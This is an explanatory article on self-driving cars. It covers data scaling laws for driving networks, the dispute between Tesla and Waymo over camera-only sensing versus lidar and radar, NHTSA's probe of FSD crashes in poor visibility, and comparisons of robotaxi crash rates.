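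Suppose a network makes 10 errors on a fixed test, a is 0.3, and 2 of the errors are the floor that more data can't remove. Ten times as much data multiplies the other 8 errors by 10^(−0.3), or about one half, which leaves 2 + 4 = 6. Another tenfold increase leaves 2 + 2 = 4, and a third leaves 3. Each step takes ten times as much data as the one before and removes about half as many errors.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured these numbers at NVIDIA. They trained a simple end-to-end network on ten datasets, from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, with driving from more than ten countries. The network receives an image from the front camera, the car's current motion and the next maneuver on the route, and it predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the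 end of that time. With N in hours, and the error scaled so that the 16-hour network scores about 1, the fit was

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × N^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours this gives 0.581, or about 0.91 meters on the road. At ten times as many hours it gives 0.558, which is only 4% better. The table shows how much more driving Naumann and colleagues estimated further gains would require, and how long two fleets would take to do it.

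| Reduction in error | Extra driving needed | 50 test cars, six hours a day | Tesla's customers, 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours | 13 days | 80 seconds |
| 3% | 29,000 hours | 3 months | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 273,000 hours | 2.5 years | 1.5 hours |

Diminishing returns hurt a small test fleet much more than they hurt Tesla, provided Tesla can upload and train on the data it needs. But no fleet could get a 7% improvement from this network, because the error would reach its minimum first. A larger network helped more than a larger dataset. When Naumann and colleagues increased the network from 18 million to 32 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller network's result at 8,192 hours.

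In Waymo's study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on up to 447,000 hours of driving, about 160 times as many as in Tesla's 2021 dataset. The company's safety drivers had driven all 5.6 million miles in Waymo's dataset by hand. (FSD customers were covering that distance about every four hours in August 2026.) The networks received five seconds of data on the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no images. They predicted how everyone would move over the next 11 seconds.

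The study's best-known exponents, 0.63 and 0.44, describe how to divide a computing budget between network size and training data, not how fast the error falls. If the budget grows tenfold, the network should become about 4.3 times larger (10^0.63) and train on about 2.8 times as many examples (10^0.44). At a given budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues took this as a possible reason to collect more driving data or sample it better. The error fell steadily as they scaled everything up, but the curve was already flattening toward a minimum. They suspected that the limited dataset and simplified inputs were partly responsible.

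Waymo's researchers also trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. This favors any company with cameras on the road, since each clip also records the driving of everybody nearby, though all of Waymo's observations came from its own sensors.

### Better predictions and better driving

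The studies disagree about whether lower prediction error makes a car drive better. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator on two quiet highway routes and measured how far each drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance rose with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometer even though prediction error kept falling. They attributed this partly to small steering errors that compound. The result may have little bearing on Tesla's network, because a car that leaves the road every kilometer is far from a usable product.

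Zheng, Yang and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). With the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they trained networks on up to four million camera and lidar recordings, about 30,000 hours in total. Prediction error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times as much data cut it by about 35%. In a simulator, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

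In Waymo's simulations, by contrast, failures kept falling as the networks, data and computing grew together. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues think they found a closer match between prediction accuracy and driving performance than earlier studies did because they changed only the scale of one simple design, while those studies compared quite different systems. Their work also left out the problem of interpreting images, which Tesla's network has to solve.

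How much more data helps also depends on the type of planner. Many planners output a single path, which works poorly for imitating drivers who do different things in the same place. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared such planners with a diffusion planner, which learns the range of paths that drivers take. In the CARLA simulator, the single-path planners improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner showed no slowdown. But the largest dataset was only about 16 times the size of the smallest, so the diffusion planner could still slow down with more data.

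Training networks to predict more than the driver's actions may also help. At each moment, a recording of a driver contains only a few numbers about steering and speed, but millions of pixels. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trained driving networks to predict future images as well as actions and found that this increased the benefit from additional data. Tesla's simulator network also learns to predict video, so Tesla may get more from each clip than these simpler networks did.

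The clearest result favors selecting data over simply adding more. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two rare kinds of lane change and merging that their network handled badly, while keeping the total dataset the same size. Doubling the examples reduced the error in those situations by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 23% to 33%. By their scaling law, quadrupling the entire dataset would reduce the average error by about 23%. A few hundred or few thousand well-chosen recordings therefore reduced error in the hard cases by at least as much as millions of ordinary ones would be expected to reduce the average error.

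In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset into categories, fitted a scaling law to each and kept adding data from whichever category had the largest predicted improvement. Their method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less of it. This supports Tesla's approach of searching a large fleet for particular situations and undermines the case for measuring progress by total mileage.

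None of these curves can be used to predict when driverless cars will arrive, because they mostly measure average error, which depends mainly on ordinary driving. In NVIDIA's dataset, 92% of the driving was staying in a lane. A network could halve its rate of serious mistakes, from one in 100,000 miles to one in 200,000, with hardly any change in its average prediction error.

### The 10-billion-mile forecast

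In January 2026, after Tesla had missed its target of unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because of reality's "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) asked why Musk had promised driverless operation in Austin only weeks earlier if the company was still so far from that total.

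Musk did not explain where the number came from or how safe the cars would be at that point. He also equated miles driven with training data. If Tesla kept video from the same share of driving as in the 2021 estimate above, 10 billion miles would yield about 300,000 miles of clips. Tesla probably keeps a larger share now, but the running total on its website doesn't show how much video it keeps.

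The total passed 10 billion miles in early May. Carscoops reported 10.03 billion, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, and noted that an unsupervised version still did not seem close. Tesla had removed the safety monitors from some robotaxis in Austin before the total reached 10 billion, and customers still had to supervise FSD afterward. At the summer's pace, the total would be above 17 billion by early December.

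In October Tesla moved its target for unsupervised FSD in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027. Even then it would work only for owners who add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, and only inside that fleet's service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Musk was more optimistic in early December, saying he was "99%" confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Minutes later, he became more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

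## Whether camera data can replace lidar and radar

More data reduces the errors a network makes with the information it receives, but it cannot restore information the sensors never captured. In the scaling formula, missing information is part of the error floor. Suppose blowing dust hides a pedestrian from every camera until the car is 20 meters away. A network trained on ten times as many clips still can't detect that pedestrian at 50 meters, though it can learn to recognize dust and slow down. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly (6 meters per second squared) can stop within 20 meters only if it is going no faster than about 29 miles per hour. Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether cameras capture enough for a car to drive at useful speeds with nobody watching the road.

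### Tesla's case for cameras alone

People drive by sight, so images must contain enough information for driving at least as well as people do. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", as reported by the financial site Finviz. A Tesla also has some advantages over a person with the same eyesight, because its cameras cover every direction at once and its software is not affected by alcohol or fatigue. Many human crashes come from inattention or bad judgment, so a car could be safer than a human driver without seeing any better.

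A network can estimate distance from clues in the video, such as the apparent size of a car, the point where its tires meet the road and the way it moves between frames. The fleet supplies examples of these clues under many conditions, but geometry limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide spans 60 pixels at a distance of 100 meters. If the network misjudges the width by one pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 1.7 meters. At 200 meters the car spans only 30 pixels, and the same mistake causes an error of nearly 7 meters. A good network can do better by combining many clues and frames, but its error still tends to grow with distance. Lidar is typically accurate to a few centimeters at either range. An error of a meter or two at 100 meters hardly matters for ordinary braking, though.

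Tesla began removing radar in May 2021, before it had shown that cameras alone were enough in all conditions. Reuters' *Tesla drops radar; is Autopilot system safe?* (2021) reported that many people in the industry doubted a camera-only system would cope with darkness, glare and bad weather. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of it. Tesla's technical reason was that its radar was noisier than its new camera network. Automotive radar of that generation judged height poorly, so a bridge over the road could look like a stopped car. In the talk on the 2021 dataset, Karpathy also showed the radar losing and regaining a car that was braking hard, while the camera network tracked it smoothly.

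When two sensors give conflicting readings, the software needs a rule for which to use. If it brakes whenever either one detects an obstacle, it will brake for overhead bridges, but if it waits until both do, it will miss obstacles that only one can detect. Musk told Electrek's editor in a private message that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that pure vision would be safer than vision with radar.

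An extra sensor doesn't have to make a system worse, though, since good software can ignore it. Suppose the camera's estimate of another car's speed is typically off by 1 meter per second and the radar's by 0.5, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average is typically off by about 0.45, which is better than either alone. Averaging becomes harmful when the radar is measuring a bridge instead of the car and the software doesn't detect the error. Networks can learn to recognize such cases from data, and Tesla claims to be good at this kind of training. Its argument is therefore much stronger against the radar it had in 2021 than against extra sensors in general. Musk conceded in the same exchange that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

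Tesla has a better argument on cost. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car it sells, which is how it got a fleet of millions. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) put the price of a complete Waymo vehicle at close to $60,000 and Tesla's cost advantage at roughly $20,000 per car. Adding lidar now would also make Tesla's existing clips less useful, because they contain no lidar measurements for a network to learn from. But lidar prices are falling. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that each of the company's six generations of hardware had cut costs drastically.

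### Waymo's case for several sensors

Dolgov gave Waymo's fullest explanation of the limits of cameras in a talk that CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quoted in August. He agreed that people can drive using only their eyes, and called cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that in a car that has to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces a "safety curve that flattens out way too early".

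Lidar and radar could prevent additional crashes even if camera-only cars were safer than human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 100 human crashes, 90 come from inattention or bad judgment and 10 happen because nobody could have seen the danger in time. A car with perfect software and cameras equal to human eyesight, driving at human speeds, would prevent the 90 but not the 10. Better sensors could prevent some of those 10. Driving more slowly could too, but trips would take longer. The real split is unknown, and it largely determines how useful lidar would be.

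Early progress can be misleading because each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort, according to Dolgov. A company that chooses the sensors that give the best early demonstrations may therefore discover the sensors' limits only after years of work.

Dolgov showed several scenes in which the camera image was nearly useless. In a Phoenix dust storm, lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In other scenes, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. Lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light. Radar also works in the dark, and its longer waves pass through fog, rain and dust much better than light does. It measures speed directly, from the change in frequency when its waves bounce off a moving object.

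Lidar can also detect a mostly hidden object from the small parts that are exposed. In one Waymo example, a car detected a pedestrian behind a bus because a few lidar pulses passed under the bus and reflected off the person's feet. A camera might have seen the feet in good light, but they would have been a small dark patch in the bus's shadow. Waymo chose all these scenes, so they show that lidar sometimes detects what cameras miss, but not how often.

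Combining different sensors also helps because they rarely fail together. If cameras and lidar each missed a hazard once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures were independent, both would miss it once in a million. Real failures are not fully independent, because heavy rain or fog can affect both. If lidar also failed in a tenth of the cases where the cameras did, both would miss the hazard once in 10,000 encounters, still only a tenth as often as cameras alone. Redundancy also helps with blocked lenses. Dolgov described a Waymo that caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Redundancy doesn't help if every sensor detects a cyclist but the software misjudges where the cyclist will go.

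Waymo's high-definition maps also supply some of the missing information. Thirumalai's post for Waymo describes them as a memory that is particularly helpful in poor visibility. A car can use a map to locate a curb hidden by fog, but not to detect a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

### Comparisons of the same system with and without lidar

Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This is the most relevant comparison either company has described, but Waymo gave no figures. Waymo also designed its system around all three sensors and has far less camera footage from customers' driving than Tesla does, so a camera-only network trained on Waymo's data may be worse than one trained on Tesla's.

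No independent comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether cameras can replace lidar and radar. A good one would train the same kind of network on the same drives, once with all the sensors and once with cameras alone, test both in daylight, darkness, glare and fog, and then repeat the experiment with much more data. If the camera-only network's disadvantage in fog shrank as the dataset grew, Tesla would have good evidence that the problem was the AI rather than the cameras. If the disadvantage stayed the same, the cameras were probably missing information that the other sensors captured.

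Tesla's test cars carry lidar, and Luminar told investors that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024. Lidar gives engineers an accurate distance for each part of a scene, which they can use to check or train a network that takes only camera images as input. This use means that Tesla considers lidar the better measuring instrument, but it is consistent with the company's claim that a car doesn't need such precise measurements while driving.

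### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in reduced visibility on October 17, 2024, after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents.

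The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver about it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla had developed software to detect poor visibility when it dropped radar in 2021. It began work on an update on June 28, 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, even though finding rare events in its fleet's data is supposed to be its main advantage. NHTSA therefore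 believes there may be more crashes.

Tesla's proposed solution to glare is "direct photon-counting", which it announced in April 2025. The term seems to mean that the network uses raw readings from the camera's sensor instead of an image processed for people to look at. Processing can throw away detail in very bright or dark areas, and a network could learn to use that detail. But if the sun overwhelms a pixel completely, or dust scatters the light before it reaches the lens, the raw reading doesn't contain the detail. NHTSA did not know in March when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

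On July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla for all the material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented these crashes. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how many of the examples used to train its visibility warnings included fog, glare or dust. The answers would help distinguish a lack of training data from a limit of the cameras. The agency also asked Tesla to justify several public statements, including a post saying that the fleet's enormous mileage lets FSD react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

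The answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to respond to eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document. The agency does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since then.

Nine crashes over billions of miles don't give a useful crash rate, particularly if some are missing from the count. They still matter for driverless cars, because FSD can respond to fog by handing control to a person, while a driverless car has to see through it, slow down or stop. A camera-only taxi could stay safe in fog by not driving, but it would then be unavailable in bad weather. It would also have to detect when its cameras can't see well enough, which is the ability NHTSA is questioning.

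### The road record

Tesla's reported total rose from one million driverless miles in early September to 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2. Kothari pointed out that the later figure may include supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. The fleet now has more than 1,300 cars by one crowd-sourced count. If those cars had driven the additional nine million miles, each would have averaged about 77 miles a day. That is plausible for a taxi, so the total could be mostly driverless, but only Tesla can confirm this.

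Waymo's safety report on 220 million driverless miles put the company's rate of serious-injury crashes 94% below that of human drivers. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported a figure of 95%. Both comparisons are Waymo's own.

The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Companies must report many minor incidents to NHTSA that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which the automation wasn't engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash, and 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles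 between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| | Miles | Crashes counted | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Those a person would probably report to police | 780,000 |
| Human drivers in the same places | 222 billion | Those a person would probably report to police | about 250,000 |
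| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, June 2025 to February 2026 | 800,000 (estimated) | All those Tesla reported to NHTSA | 57,000 |

Tesla's figure is not comparable with the other two. It comes from the 14 crashes in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and most of the driving was done with safety monitors in the cars. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares that rate with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles of human driving. But if 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to police, as in the IIHS sample, there were about three, or one per 260,000 miles, which would be close to the human rate. The true share could well be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents in 2025. There were so few crashes that the robotaxis could have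 been better or considerably worse than people.

In July Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 driverless miles, according to Compton. This is also weak evidence, because Tesla didn't define "notable" and the distance is short. At the human rate in the table, a driver would average about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance and have about a one in five chance of having none.

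More recent reports raise concerns but don't establish a reliable crash rate. Tesla's Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but Tesla hasn't published their mileage separately. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, counted 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argued that crashes had risen faster than mileage. But Tesla's mileage figures are inconsistent. Daily FSD mileage grew by a factor of 2.6 to more than five, depending on the figures used, so the crash rate may have stayed level or fallen. City driving also made up a larger share of the miles, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

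NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. Hill and Parkinson (2026) noted in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions hide further details of Tesla's crashes. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Better comparisons would be possible if the agency published those figures.

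Even matching crash rates would not show how much of Waymo's record comes from lidar and radar. Waymo also has detailed maps, much more driverless experience and a separate onboard system that checks each planned path against traffic laws and the limits of physics. The two companies' cars also drive in different places. IIHS found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and that its cars crashed 4% more often than people in Austin, where the sample was small. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported a similar advantage for Phoenix. Sensors can't easily explain such differences within one company's fleet.

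If Tesla's driverless cars matched Waymo's crash rate on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather, cameras would be good enough for those conditions, but if they did worse, either the cameras or the software could be at fault. Crash rates broken down by light and weather would help distinguish the two, because lidar and radar should help most in darkness, glare, fog and dust. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many miles each fleet drives in those conditions, and federal rules don't make either company report that.
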